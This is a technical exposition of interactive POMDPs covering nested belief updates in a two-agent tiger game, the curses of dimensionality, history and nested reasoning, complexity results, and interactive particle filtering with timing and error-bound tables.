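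Suppose that happens, and $i$ again hears a growl from the left and no creak. Agent $i$'s belief that the tiger is on the left rises to 0.97. If $j$ has also heard two growls from the left, its belief is only 0.95, because a level-0 $j$ allows for a 0.2 chance at each step that $i$ opened a door, whereas $i$ knows that $j$ listened. After the update, $i$ assigns a probability of about 0.70 to $j$ having heard two left growls, 0.26 to one from each side and 0.04 to two right growls. If $j$ has one step left, these are also the probabilities that it will open the right door, listen and open the left door, respectively. Under the noise model, those probabilities would still be 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1.

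Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz repeat the first of these updates using random samples instead of exact probabilities, and also get 0.85 for the tiger.

### Using the update without planning

The belief update is useful even to an agent that does no planning. Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni (2026), in *What Do You Think I Think?*, use it so that a computer learner can track what its human teacher thinks the learner knows. They do not solve the I-POMDP, a step they describe as the most computationally demanding.

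The teacher has a secret rule for sorting cards into two bins, such as "red cards in bin 1, blue cards in bin 2, green cards in either", and teaches it by placing one card at a time. The learner has a level-2 belief, in which each interactive state pairs a possible rule with a model of the teacher, which includes the teacher's belief about what the learner has worked out.

Some of the teacher models represent a teacher who makes a systematic error. A teacher who judges by resemblance may keep placing red and blue cards because they look like the rule, and forget the cards that would rule out sorting by shape. Callaghan and colleagues represent this error by altering the observation probabilities in the teacher's model, which is another way to relax the assumption that a modelled agent makes no mistakes. The learner gives more probability to the teacher models that correctly predict the teacher's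 actions. When the learner's belief differs enough from the belief it thinks the teacher attributes to it, the learner tells the teacher what it is still unsure about.

In simulations, the learner identified the correct model of the teacher with probability at least 0.9. In a study with 30 participants, people chose more informative cards when teaching this learner than when teaching one that did not model them.

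### Choosing an action

To plan, $i$ needs the value of each belief. The equation has the same form as the one for a POMDP:

$$V_t(b_i) = \max_{a_i} \Big[ \sum_{is} b_i(is)\, ER_i(is,a_i) + \gamma \sum_{o_i} \Pr(o_i \mid a_i,b_i)\, V_{t-1}(b_i^{a_i,o_i}) \Big]$$

$$ER_i(is,a_i) = \sum_{a_j} \Pr(a_j \mid \theta_j)\, R_i(is,a_i,a_j)$$

Here $b_i^{a_i,o_i}$ is $i$'s belief after the interactive belief update, and $ER_i$ is the reward $i$ expects in an interactive state, averaged over the actions predicted by that state's model of $j$. Agent $i$ maximises over its own actions only and treats $j$'s actions as events to predict. In a game with a fixed number of steps, $j$'s horizon shrinks along with $i$'s, so $i$ solves a shorter planning problem for $j$ at each later step.

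Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz concluded that, despite the resemblance, converting the problem into a POMDP to use an existing solver is not straightforward. The POMDP's transition function would have to describe how $j$'s nested beliefs change, and defining it would require solving $j$'s models.

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi prove that several useful properties of POMDPs also hold for interactive POMDPs. The current belief is a sufficient statistic for the history of $i$'s observations, since the update needs only the old belief, the last action and the new observation. This holds for the full distribution over interactive states, including correlations between the physical state and $j$'s belief.

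Value iteration also still works for any finite nesting level. This method starts from any reasonable estimate of the values and applies the value equation repeatedly. With discounting, each round shrinks the largest error by a factor of at least $\gamma$, so the estimates converge on a single solution. If no reward is larger than $R_{max}$, the number of rounds needed to bring the error below $\varepsilon$ is

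$$N = \left\lceil \frac{\log \big( R_{max} / (\varepsilon (1-\gamma)) \big)}{\log (1/\gamma)} \right\rceil$$

With a largest reward or penalty of 100, a discount factor of 0.9 and a tolerated error of 0.1, this comes to 88 rounds. The formula is the same as for a POMDP and does not depend on the nesting level. However, each round takes much more work than in a POMDP because it has to cover every interactive belief that $i$ could hold.

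Each useful conditional plan still defines a flat surface over beliefs, and the value of a belief is the height of the highest surface at that point. An alpha vector now needs a value for every interactive state. Consider the two-step plan of listening, then opening the right door after a left growl or listening again after a right growl. Suppose the tiger is on the left. If $j$'s belief is 0.5, $j$ listens, the tiger stays and the plan is worth 7.35, as it is to a lone agent. If $j$'s belief is 0.99, $j$ opens the right door at once, the game puts the tiger behind a random door and the plan is worth −4.75. The plan's value therefore depends on $j$'s belief as well as the tiger's position. Since that belief can be any number from 0 to 1, the alpha "vector" is really a pair of curves, one for each position of the tiger.

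### Comparison with the noise model

In 2005, Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi compared a level-1 planner with one that used the noise model. The level-1 planner initially treated every belief that $j$ could hold about the tiger as equally likely. The noise planner never changed its probabilities.

With a horizon of one step, the two planners assign the same value to every belief, because $j$'s actions cannot affect $i$'s reward within that step.

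At two steps, the level-1 planner expects more than the noise planner because it accounts for how many steps $j$ has left, not yet because it follows $j$'s changing belief. The noise probabilities describe a $j$ on its last step, but a $j$ with two steps left is more cautious and opens a door only if its belief is below about 0.045 or above about 0.955. The level-1 planner therefore puts the chance that $j$ disturbs the tiger at 0.09, while the noise planner puts it at 0.2. If $i$'s belief is 0.9, the best plan is worth about 4.1 under the level-1 model, 3.0 under the noise model, and 4.9 for an agent alone with the tiger.

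Some of these differences do not represent extra reward, because each planner computes values from its own model of $j$, and a higher curve may only reflect a more optimistic forecast. At a belief of 0.9, both planners listen and then open the right door after a left growl, so they would receive the same reward. The better model increases reward where it changes the plan. At a belief of 0.96, the noise planner opens the right door immediately because its model predicts that the tiger may move, and this plan is worth 4.6 over the two steps. The level-1 planner predicts that the tiger will stay and listens first, which is worth about 5.4 if its model of $j$ is right.

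The gap widens at three steps because the I-POMDP planner also benefits from tracking $j$'s belief. Suppose $i$ has listened once and heard a left growl and no creak. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi calculate that, with two steps to go, $i$ expects $j$ to open the left door with probability 0.009, listen with probability 0.966 and open the right door with probability 0.025. The noise planner still assigns these actions probabilities of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1.

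The 0.966 is probably too high. In Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi's graphs, $i$'s belief about a $j$ that has just listened consists of flat stretches, but Bayes' rule does not spread $j$'s beliefs evenly. If $j$'s earlier belief was anywhere between 0.86 and 0.955, a left growl moves it into the narrow range from 0.955 to 0.973, where $j$ opens the right door. The curve should therefore be much higher in that range than they draw it. Allowing for this gives about 0.03, 0.90 and 0.08. This prediction is still better than the noise model's and still gives $j$ a higher probability of opening the right door than the left, but the advantage at three steps is probably smaller than it appears in the 2005 graphs.

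### What a creak changes

The level-1 planner's three-step policy also makes use of the creaks, which the noise planner ignores.

When $j$ opens a door, the game resets the tiger's position, so the growls $i$ heard earlier are no longer evidence of where the tiger is. The growl $i$ hears along with the door's creak is still good evidence, because it comes from the tiger's new position. After opening a door, $j$ has no idea where the tiger is, and one more growl will not make $j$ sure enough to open another. So $i$ can expect the tiger to stay put for the next two steps.

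Suppose $i$ starts with a belief of 0.85 that the tiger is behind the left door and no information about $j$'s belief. It listens and hears a growl from the right together with a creak. The creak raises the probability that $j$ opened a door from 0.09 to only about 0.48, because $j$ seldom opens a door this early and $i$ hears a creak from one side or the other 10% of the time even when $j$ listens. The creak therefore moves $i$'s belief only about halfway to 0.5, from 0.85 to 0.68, and the growl lowers it to 0.27. If $i$ then hears a second growl from the right and no creak, its belief falls to about 0.06, and it opens the left door, where it originally thought the tiger probably was.

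If the first growl had come with silence, $i$ would have kept its earlier information. The same two growls would have left its belief at about 0.15, and it would have listened on the last step. A noise planner's belief ends up at about 0.11 with or without the creak, so it listens in both cases. After the creak, listening earns −1, while opening the left door has an expected value of about 3.2.

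## The three curses and how they multiply

The tiger-game examples so far have had two physical states, one other agent and at most three steps. Larger problems soon become too expensive to solve exactly, and Hoang and Low attribute this to three "curses":

- The curse of dimensionality is the cost of representing a belief over a very large, possibly infinite, set of interactive states.
- The curse of history is the growth in the number of future beliefs and plans as the planner looks further ahead.
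- The curse of nested reasoning is the worsening of both when the planner models what the other agent believes about it.

### Dimensionality

A belief over $n$ states has $n-1$ dimensions, because its probabilities add up to 1. In the tiger game, a lone agent's belief has one dimension. In an I-POMDP, $n$ is the number of interactive states, which include agent $j$'s belief about the tiger. That belief can be any number from 0 to 1, so $n$ is infinite even with two doors.

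Rounding every probability to a multiple of 0.1 makes the interactive state space finite. A level-0 $j$ then has 11 possible beliefs, and a level-1 $i$ has 22 interactive states. But there are 44,352,165 ways to distribute probability over 22 states in steps of 0.1, and a level-2 planner has to consider each of them for each position of the tiger, which makes nearly 89 million interactive states.

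The planner can instead start with a short list of models of $j$ and rule out the rest. The list does not stay short, because $j$'s belief changes in a different way for each observation it might receive. If a solver allows for every action $j$ could take, $M$ initial models can lead to as many as

$$M\,(|A_j|\,|\Omega_j|)^t$$

models after $t$ steps. If each model predicts a single action, the limit is $M\,|\Omega_j|^t$.

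Hoang and Low recorded this growth in 2013, in a game with 10 physical states and with 3 actions and 8 observations for each agent. An earlier solver that they tested needed 66,110 interactive states to plan two steps ahead and 1,587,010 to plan three, an increase by a factor of 24, which is the number of actions times the number of observations. Starting with 11 initial beliefs would give exactly the smaller figure, since each grows into $1 + 24 + 576 = 601$ beliefs over two steps, and $10 \times 11 \times 601 = 66{,}110$. With 10 observations instead of 8, the count rose from 102,410 to 3,073,110, a factor of 30. In both games the solver ran out of memory at three steps, on a server with 24 GB.

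### History

A planner that knows its current belief can look ahead by considering each action it might take and each observation that might follow. At step $t$ it could hold up to

$$(|A_i|\,|\Omega_i|)^{t-1}$$

different beliefs. In the two-agent tiger game, $i$ has three actions and six observations. As Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz calculate, this allows 18 beliefs at the second step and 324 at the third. At the fifth step the limit is 104,976.

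The tiger game has far fewer distinct beliefs than the formula allows, because many histories lead to the same belief. A lone agent's belief depends only on how many more growls it has heard from one side than from the other since a door last opened. At the fifth step it has 1,296 possible histories but only nine possible beliefs. In the two-agent game, opening a door resets the tiger, so 12 of the 18 branches from each belief lead to a single belief if $j$ is at level 0. Each belief therefore leads to at most seven different beliefs at the next step, which gives at most 2,401 at the fifth. The growth is still exponential, and a solver benefits only if it detects the repeated beliefs.

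The number of plans grows even faster than the number of beliefs. With six observations instead of the lone agent's two, there are already 2,187 two-step plans and about $3.3 \times 10^{20}$ three-step plans. Finding the best plan for every belief is therefore harder than starting from a known belief and exploring what could follow. Pineau and colleagues give the worst case for the harder task as doubly exponential in the horizon, which means that the exponent grows exponentially.

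### Nested reasoning

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi measure the computation that nesting requires by the number of POMDPs a planner has to solve. Suppose $i$ considers $M$ models of $j$, each of which includes $M$ models of $i$, and so on down to level 0. A level-$l$ planner then has to solve on the order of $M^l$ POMDPs.

With $M = 50$, a level-1 planner solves 50 level-0 models to predict $j$. A level-2 planner considers 50 level-1 models of $j$, each of which contains 50 level-0 models of $i$, so it solves 2,500 problems at the bottom level. A level-3 planner solves 125,000 at the bottom level, plus 2,550 at the levels in between. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023) uses the same formula and gives 256 POMDPs for four models and four levels.

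Measured run times follow this pattern. Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz represent a belief by $N$ random samples, each containing a model of $j$ whose own belief may be another $N$ samples. On a 1.7 GHz Pentium IV, one belief update in the tiger game with $N = 500$ took 0.15 seconds at level 1 and 2 minutes 23 seconds at level 2, nearly 1,000 times as long. With $N = 1{,}000$, the level-2 update took about 2,100 times as long as the level-1 update. Doubling the number of samples roughly doubled the slowdown from the extra level.

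### How the costs multiply

These costs compound because each model inside a belief has its own belief and its own planning problem. Suppose $i$ is at level 1 in the tiger game, has three steps to plan and considers 50 possible beliefs for $j$. Its initial belief consists of $2 \times 50 = 100$ probabilities. Each model predicts one action, after which $j$ could receive any of six observations, so a belief can grow to 600 probabilities at the second step and 3,600 at the third. Agent $i$ also has up to 18 possible beliefs at the second step and 324 at the third. The planning tree therefore contains up to

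$$100 + 18 \times 600 + 324 \times 3{,}600 = 1{,}177{,}300$$

probabilities.

A fourth step multiplies the total by 108, to about 127 million. The growth in $i$'s own histories accounts for a factor of 18. The remaining factor of 6 comes from $j$'s observations, which make each of $i$'s beliefs larger. Looking further ahead therefore worsens both the curse of dimensionality and the curse of history.

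Before $i$ can fill in this tree, it must solve the 50 models of $j$. At level 0 this takes relatively little computation, since each model needs a tree of at most $1 + 18 + 324 = 343$ beliefs and a single number specifies each belief. If $i$ is at level 2, each of the 50 models is a level-1 planner with a tree of up to 1,177,300 probabilities. Predicting $j$'s first action can then require computing about 59 million probabilities before $i$ considers any plan of its own.

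These totals count identical beliefs separately. Merging identical beliefs would make the totals much smaller, but an extra step could still multiply the level-1 total by 14, because $i$ would have up to seven new beliefs and each model of $j$ could split in two.

### More agents

With several other agents, $i$'s belief has to cover combinations of their models, because agents that heard the same tiger are likely to hold similar beliefs and a separate belief about each agent would miss that correlation. If there are $K$ other agents and $M$ models of each, the number of interactive states is $|S|\,M^K$. Even with two physical states and two models per agent, 29 other agents require more than a billion probabilities, or about 4 GB at four bytes each. In *Scalable Algorithms for Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Multiagent Systems*, Sonu (2015) likewise estimates that one belief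 in a 30-agent problem would take a few gigabytes.

According to Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz, an exact solution requires solving up to the order of $(KM^K)^l$ models, where $K$ is the number of other agents, $M$ is the number of models of each, and $l$ is the level. For two other agents with 50 models each, that is 5,000 models at level 1. This bound counts a model once for every combination in which it appears. But an agent's plan depends only on its own model, so a solver that stores its results has to solve only 100. The main burden of extra agents is therefore representing beliefs and joint actions.

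Planning time rises quickly in practice. Sonu tested a problem in which the police decide where to send two troops among three protest sites. Planning two steps ahead took 1 second with two protesters, 39 seconds with four and 603 seconds with five. A second version of the program used the fact that the outcome depends on how many protesters of each kind go to a site, not on which ones. It took 0.6 seconds with five protesters and found a plan of equal value.

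Counting how many agents take each action leaves far fewer cases to consider. If 100 agents each have three actions, there are about $5 \times 10^{47}$ joint actions but only 5,151 possible sets of counts. By also discarding poor plans early, Sonu solved a problem with 2,000 protesters over four steps in just under six hours. Counting doesn't work where it matters which agent acts.

### Complexity classes

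Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi state that solving an I-POMDP, like solving a POMDP, is PSPACE-hard for finite horizons and undecidable for infinite ones. They infer this from the count of $M^l$ POMDPs and from earlier proofs about POMDPs, and give no separate proof.

I-POMDPs are at least as hard as POMDPs, because an ordinary POMDP is an I-POMDP in which the other agent's actions have no effect. Any method that solved every I-POMDP would therefore also solve every POMDP.

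It is harder to show that I-POMDPs are no worse than POMDPs. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi suggest that the finite-horizon problem is usually PSPACE-complete, meaning that it is PSPACE-hard but can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory. Counting POMDPs does not prove this, because above level 0 the number of interactive states can multiply at every step. The suggestion is still plausible, because a program could work through $j$'s possible observation histories one at a time and reuse the same memory, although this would take exponential time. A proof would have to show that this works at every level of nesting. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* also relies on the 1987 proof for POMDPs.

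Undecidability means that no program can always determine whether some plan reaches a given value over an infinite horizon. Value iteration with discounting can still get as close to the best value as desired.

*Constant-Memory Strategies in Stochastic Games* (2025) analyses a simpler problem in which $i$ sees the physical state and every action, but does not know which of several fixed strategies its opponents are using. Each strategy depends only on a limited number of recent steps. The paper proves that finding $i$'s best response reduces to solving an infinite-horizon POMDP whose hidden part is the opponents' strategy. So even without nesting, uncertainty about the other agents is enough to make a problem with a fully visible world a POMDP. But these POMDPs form a special class whose complexity is still an open question.

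Planning for a team belongs to a harder class. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) reports that finite-horizon Dec-POMDPs with two or more agents are NEXP-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time. Therefore, no polynomial-time algorithm can solve them all. PSPACE-hardness rules out such an algorithm only if some problems in PSPACE can't be solved in polynomial time.

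The difference arises because a Dec-POMDP solver has to find a plan for every agent, while an I-POMDP solver has to find a plan for only one.

### Two curses or three?

The names of the first two curses come from research on single agents. Pineau and colleagues describe dimensionality as the well-known curse and history as the lesser-known one. The two are related because a larger belief space has room for more distinct histories, but they "often act independently". The number of plans can be enormous even when there are few states, and a problem with many states may have few histories that matter. In robotics, programs could already update beliefs over a million states in real time, while exact planning seemed infeasible beyond a few dozen states.

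Experiments on I-POMDPs show the same separation. Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz compared the tiger game with a machine-maintenance problem that has three physical states instead of two but 8 branches per step instead of 18. On a 2.0 GHz Pentium IV, a solver that placed a grid over the interactive states planned three steps in 11 minutes for the tiger game and 21 minutes for the maintenance problem, while a solver that sampled the states took 104 seconds and 35 seconds. Sampling reduced the time added by the extra state, so the number of branches mattered more.

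Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz list only the curses of dimensionality and history, and treat nesting as a contributor to dimensionality. The rounding example supports this view, since one more level of nesting increased the number of interactive states from 22 to 89 million. Hoang and Low called nesting a third curse in 2013, but agreed that it makes planning harder through its effect on the other two. Sonu's thesis lists four curses: dimensionality, history, a "curse of agent modeling", which refers to the way $j$'s possible models multiply at each step, and a "curse of many agents". Nested reasoning is not on that list, although the thesis uses the phrase once.

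One reason to treat nesting as a separate curse is that storing and reusing solutions can reduce the computation it adds without changing the other two curses. Suppose every version of $j$ considers the same 50 models of $i$, perhaps with different probabilities, and each of those considers the same 50 models of $j$. A solver then needs only 50 solutions per level, or 150 for three levels instead of 125,000. Agent $i$ still considers 50 models of $j$ and still has 18 branches per step. The reduction disappears if each model has its own list of lower-level models.

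Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz suggest using fewer samples at deeper levels because deeply nested beliefs probably have less effect on the best plan. If each level has $r$ times as many samples as the level above, with $r$ below 1, they calculate a total of at most $N/(1-r)$. This is correct only under the same condition, that all the samples at one level share a single set at the next. With $N = 100$ and $r = 0.5$, their formula gives at most 200. If each sample has its own set, three levels require $100 \times 50 \times 25 = 125{,}000$ samples at the bottom, although this is an eighth of the number required without the reduction.

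Nesting therefore passes the test, but it differs from dimensionality and history, which already affect a level-0 planner. Nesting adds little work if each agent considers only one model of the other, because $M^l$ is then 1 at every level. Most of the work it adds comes from multiplying work that the other curses create, so a solver that reduces $M$ also reduces the effect of nesting. Cutting $M$ from 50 to 10 lowers the level-3 count from 125,000 to 1,000. Each further level would still multiply the work by 10, however, so judging solvers on nesting separately is useful.

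The table gives a standard for each curse, assuming that the other quantities stay fixed.

| Curse | What grows in an exact solution | What would count as relief |
|---|---|---|
| Dimensionality | Interactive states, which combine every physical state with every model of $j$ | More physical states or models of $j$ add little to the cost of a belief |
| History | Reachable beliefs, which each step multiplies by up to $i$'s actions times its observations | Each further step adds a similar amount of work instead of multiplying it |
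| Nested reasoning | POMDPs to solve, which each level multiplies by the number of models | Each further level adds a similar amount of work instead of multiplying it |

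## Interactive particle filtering: sampling the beliefs

An exact belief update must keep every interactive state with positive probability, and the number of these states multiplies with each observation $j$ might have received. The interactive particle filter, which Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz set out in 2009, instead keeps a random sample of fixed size. It was the first generally applicable method for solving I-POMDPs approximately, and it mainly addresses the curse of dimensionality.

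### An ordinary particle filter

A particle is one possible state, and a set of particles represents a belief. If 85 of 100 particles have the tiger on the left, the belief that it is there is 0.85. After each action and observation, an ordinary particle filter moves every particle to a new state, drawn at random from the transition probabilities. It then gives each particle a weight equal to the probability of the actual observation in that state. Finally, it resamples by drawing a new set of the same size from the weighted one, so that heavily weighted particles tend to appear several times and lightly weighted ones tend to vanish. Without resampling, a few particles would soon have nearly all the weight.

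Suppose a lone agent in the tiger game has 50 particles on each side, listens, and hears a growl from the left. The particles stay where they are, since listening does not move the tiger. Each left particle gets a weight of 0.85 and each right particle 0.15. Resampling 100 particles by weight then gives 85 left particles on average, though the count is typically off by three or four.

### The interactive version

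Each particle in the interactive filter is an interactive state, consisting of a physical state and a model of $j$. For a level-1 planner, the belief inside that model is a list of probabilities, while for a level-2 planner it is another set of $N$ particles, each containing a model of $i$. To build the initial set, the program draws a physical state and a frame for $j$ from $i$'s prior, then a belief for $j$ to go with them, and repeats this down to the lowest level.

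One update goes as follows:

1. For each particle, solve $j$'s model to find its best action. If several actions tie, draw one of them at random.
2. Draw the next physical state, given both agents' actions.
3. Make one copy of the particle for every observation $j$ could receive, and update $j$'s belief in each copy. If $j$ is at level 0, this is the exact POMDP update. If $j$ is at a higher level, run the interactive filter on $j$'s own particles.
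4. Weight each copy by the probability that $j$ would receive that observation, then multiply by the probability of what $i$ observed.
5. Rescale the weights so that they add up to 1, and draw $N$ particles from the $N|\Omega_j|$ weighted copies.

Drawing a single observation for $j$ in step 3 would avoid the copies. Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz call that statistically equivalent but prefer the copies because each extra random draw adds error. When $N$ is small, the beliefs that $j$ would form after an unlikely observation could disappear from the sample.

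The copies require a lot of computation when beliefs are nested. In the tiger game, $j$ has six possible observations, so a level-2 update with 500 particles runs the level-1 filter 3,000 times. Each of those runs performs 3,000 level-0 updates, for a total of 9 million.

Solving $j$'s models also takes a lot of computation, which influenced the choice of method. Some versions of Markov chain Monte Carlo, another family of sampling methods, propose samples and reject many of them, so the program might solve a model of $j$ and then discard it. A particle filter uses every model it solves.

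As $N$ grows, the filter's belief converges on the exact one.

### Two particles in the tiger game

Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz illustrate the filter with two particles, in the case where $i$ listens and hears a growl from the left and no creak. The tiger is on the left in one particle and on the right in the other, and $j$'s belief is 0.5 in both. Each particle splits into two copies, one for each growl $j$ might hear (ignoring creaks). The two left copies get weights of 0.85 × 0.765 = 0.650 and 0.15 × 0.765 = 0.115, and the two right copies get 0.020 and 0.115. Rescaled, the weights are 0.7225, 0.1275, 0.0225 and 0.1275, the same four probabilities as in the exact update. They match because the two particles represent the prior exactly and no step so far has been random, since $j$ has only one best action and the tiger cannot move.

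Resampling introduces the error. A set of two particles can represent only three beliefs about the tiger: 0, 0.5 and 1. Drawing two particles from the four copies gives two on the left 72% of the time, one on each side 25.5% of the time and two on the right 2% of the time. The average belief is still 0.85, but no single result is close to it. When both particles are on the right, $i$ is certain of the wrong door, and further growls can't correct the mistake because no particle with the tiger on the left is left to gain weight.

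### Speed and accuracy of the update

For comparison, Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz wrote a program that laid a regular grid over the interactive states and calculated the probability at each grid point. With equal numbers of grid points and particles, the two methods were about equally accurate. The tiger and machine-maintenance times below come from a 1.7 GHz Pentium IV with 512 MB of memory, and the drone times from a 3.0 GHz Xeon with 2 GB.

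| Problem | Level | Particles or grid points | Filter | Grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 1 | 500 | 0.148 s | 21.65 s |
| Tiger | 1 | 1,000 | 0.332 s | 1 min 25 s |
| Tiger | 2 | 500 | 2 min 23 s | 34 min 40 s |
| Tiger | 2 | 1,000 | 11 min 41 s | 77 min 3 s |
| Maintenance | 1 | 500 | 0.452 s | 1 min 0 s |
| Maintenance | 2 | 500 | 1 min 38 s | 24 min 55 s |
| Drone | 1 | 500 | 2.9 s | 3 min 37 s |
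| Drone | 2 | 100 | 2 min 56 s | could not run |

At level 1 in the tiger game, the particle filter was about 150 times as fast as the grid with 500 points and more than 250 times as fast with 1,000. At level 2, doubling the sample reduced the filter's speed advantage from about 15-fold to 7-fold. A level-2 belief has $N$ particles inside each of $N$ particles, so doubling $N$ should quadruple the work. The measured time increased by a factor of 4.9.

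Part of the filter's lead over the grid program comes from two differences unrelated to sampling beliefs. The filter solved $j$'s models approximately and followed only one of $j$'s best actions, while the grid program solved the models exactly and followed every action that tied for best.

Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz measured accuracy with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. The divergence from a near-exact answer fell steadily as they added particles, but level-2 beliefs needed considerably more particles than level-1 beliefs for similar accuracy. Errors did not visibly accumulate over a short run of three consecutive updates with 5,000 particles, after which the peaks of the estimated curves were in the right places and the areas under them were about right.

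The drone problem was the largest of the three. An unmanned aircraft searches a three-by-three grid of sectors for a target, such as a terrorist in a safe house. It can move to a neighbouring sector, or hover and listen for a noisy report of the target's row. The target may receive a warning and move, so the aircraft tracks what the target believes about the aircraft's position. The model records each agent's row and whether the agent is in the centre column or a side column, which gives six positions per agent and 36 physical states. Each agent has five actions and three observations.

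With few particles, the divergence was larger in this problem than in the two smaller ones, and Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz take this as evidence that the filter does not fully overcome the curse of dimensionality. This is consistent with the theory of particle filters, in which halving the typical error takes about four times as many particles regardless of the number of states, but a larger state space has a larger error for the same number of particles. Choosing a lower $N$ therefore reduces the computation needed for a belief but makes the belief less accurate.

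Particle filtering also helps with extra agents. If there are $K$ other agents, each particle contains one model of each, so a level-$l$ planner solves on the order of $(KN)^l$ models, whereas the bound for an exact solution has $K$ in an exponent. With two other agents and 50 possible models of each, an exact belief covers 2,500 combinations for every physical state. Fifty particles cover at most 50 of these combinations, and how well they approximate the belief depends on whether the probability is concentrated on a few combinations.

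*Learning Others' Intentional Models in Multi-Agent Settings Using Interactive POMDPs* (Han and Gmytrasiewicz, 2018) uses the same kind of sampling to learn other agents' intentional models from observations. The 2009 experiments had instead assumed that $i$ already knew $j$'s frame.

### Planning with particles, and an error bound

To choose an action, the planner starts from its current particles and builds a tree of the beliefs it could reach, running the filter once for each action and observation. It then works backwards through the tree, averaging rewards over the particles at each belief.

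Value iteration is no longer guaranteed to converge, because the filter is random and can produce a different set of particles each time from the same belief, action and observation. Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz therefore plan for a fixed number of steps and accept a further error if the real problem lasts longer.

For level-1 planners they derive a limit on the error that sampling adds. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of random samples, says that with probability at least $1-\delta$ an average over $N$ particles is within

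$$\varepsilon = (\alpha_{max} - \alpha_{min}) \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2N}}$$

of the true value. Here $\alpha_{max}$ and $\alpha_{min}$ are the largest and smallest values that a plan has in any interactive state. If $E_t$ is the error with $t$ steps to go, then

$$E_t \le (1-\delta)\,2\varepsilon + \delta\,\frac{R_{max}-R_{min}}{1-\gamma} + \gamma E_{t-1}$$

The first term covers the likely case, in which the sample is good. The second covers the remaining cases under the worst possible behaviour, and the third carries over the error from later steps.

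The table compares this bound with the worst errors that Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz observed, using $\delta = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$. The trivial bound is the difference between the best and worst total rewards that any behaviour could produce. In the tiger game, this difference is 110 for one step and $110 + 0.9 \times 110 = 209$ for two.

| Problem | Steps | Particles | Observed error | Error bound | Trivial bound |
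|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 2 | 100 | 5.61 | 64.73 | 209 |
| Tiger | 2 | 1,000 | 0 | 41.53 | 209 |
| Tiger | 3 | 100 | 4.39 | 120.90 | 298.1 |
| Tiger | 3 | 1,000 | 2.76 | 77.57 | 298.1 |
| Maintenance | 2 | 100 | 0.28 | 4.58 | 8.84 |
| Maintenance | 2 | 1,000 | 0.23 | 2.05 | 8.84 |

The bound is tighter than the trivial one but gives little practical assurance. From an even start, the best two-step plan in the tiger game is worth about −2, so a guarantee of being within 64.73 of that allows almost any mistake. The observed error of 5.61 is much smaller but not negligible, since it is close to the 5.5 that $i$ would lose by opening a door after a single growl.

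The published bounds for the tiger game are also somewhat too low. They match the formula if $\varepsilon$ is included once, but the formula includes it twice, which would raise the first figure from 64.73 to 98.7. Hoeffding's inequality applies to a plan fixed before sampling, but the planner picks whichever plan looks best on the sample. Allowing for that choice would loosen the bound further.

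At level 2 and above, Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz found no bound tighter than the trivial one. A level-1 planner's particles contain exact level-0 beliefs, so a good enough solution of $j$'s model predicts $j$'s action correctly. A level-2 planner has only a sample of $j$'s belief, and a small sampling error can move that belief across a threshold where $j$'s action changes. If $j$ has one step left in the tiger game and its true belief is 0.91, 100 particles will put the estimate below the threshold of 0.9 about 29% of the time. The predicted action is then wrong, and in the worst case it is the error that lowers $i$'s reward the most. A bound has to allow for that case even if it is rare.

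### Sampling observations

The filter makes each belief in the planning tree smaller but leaves the number of beliefs unchanged, so it does not reduce the curse of history, and planning time still rises steeply with the number of steps. On a 2.0 GHz Pentium IV with 2 GB of memory, the filter-based planner took 1.4 seconds to plan two steps in the tiger game and just over 19 minutes to plan four, and it ran out of memory at five. In the maintenance problem, which has fewer branches per step, it planned five steps in 18 minutes. The grid-based planner could not plan more than three steps in either problem.

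Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz propose a separate remedy, reachability tree sampling, in the same paper. For each action at each belief, the planner draws a fixed number $N_\Omega$ of observations according to their probabilities and builds branches only for those. The number of beliefs at step $t$ is then at most $(|A_i| N_\Omega)^{t-1}$ instead of $(|A_i||\Omega_i|)^{t-1}$.

The tiger game experiments used eight sampled observations for each action, and six beyond the fifth step. Although only six different observations are possible, drawing eight still saves work because draws often repeat and leave some observations out. Suppose $i$ considers both doors equally likely and is sure that $j$ will listen. If $i$ listens, it hears a growl and no creak 90% of the time, so eight draws contain only about 2.7 different observations on average. If $i$ opens a door, all six observations are equally likely,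 and eight draws contain about 4.6 different ones on average. Across the three actions (listening and opening either door), the belief has about 12 branches instead of 18.

| Steps planned in the tiger game | All observations | Sampled observations |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 s | 0.9 s |
| 3 | 1 min 44 s | 15 s |
| 4 | 19 min 17 s | 2 min 53 s |
| 5 | out of memory | 4 min 13 s |
| 6 | out of memory | 7 min 30 s |
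| 7 | out of memory | 11 min 52 s |

Sampling extended the horizon from four steps to seven. From the fourth step on, the run time less than doubled with each added step, although the sampled tree should still have grown at least tenfold. Using fewer particles at the longer horizons may explain some of the difference, but Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz don't report how many they used at each horizon.

The drawback is that the plan may have no branch for a rare observation. When both agents listen, eight draws have a 43% chance of including no creak, and a creak can change which door $i$ should open. An agent that replans after every step can recover, because it uses only the first action of each plan, but the forecast used to choose that action would still be slightly wrong.

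In simulated games over three and four steps, the average reward rose quickly with the first few observation samples and then levelled off. It was slightly higher with 100 particles than with 50. For comparison, a planner that acted at random averaged about −85 over three steps and −109 over four. Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz acknowledge that this is a weak baseline, which they chose because they had no similar solver to compare against.

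Sampling saves little time when there are few possible observations. The aircraft in the drone problem has only three, so a few draws usually include all of them. On the Xeon, planning three steps took 19 minutes with sampling and 21 minutes without. Sampling did make it possible to plan four steps, which took just over two hours.

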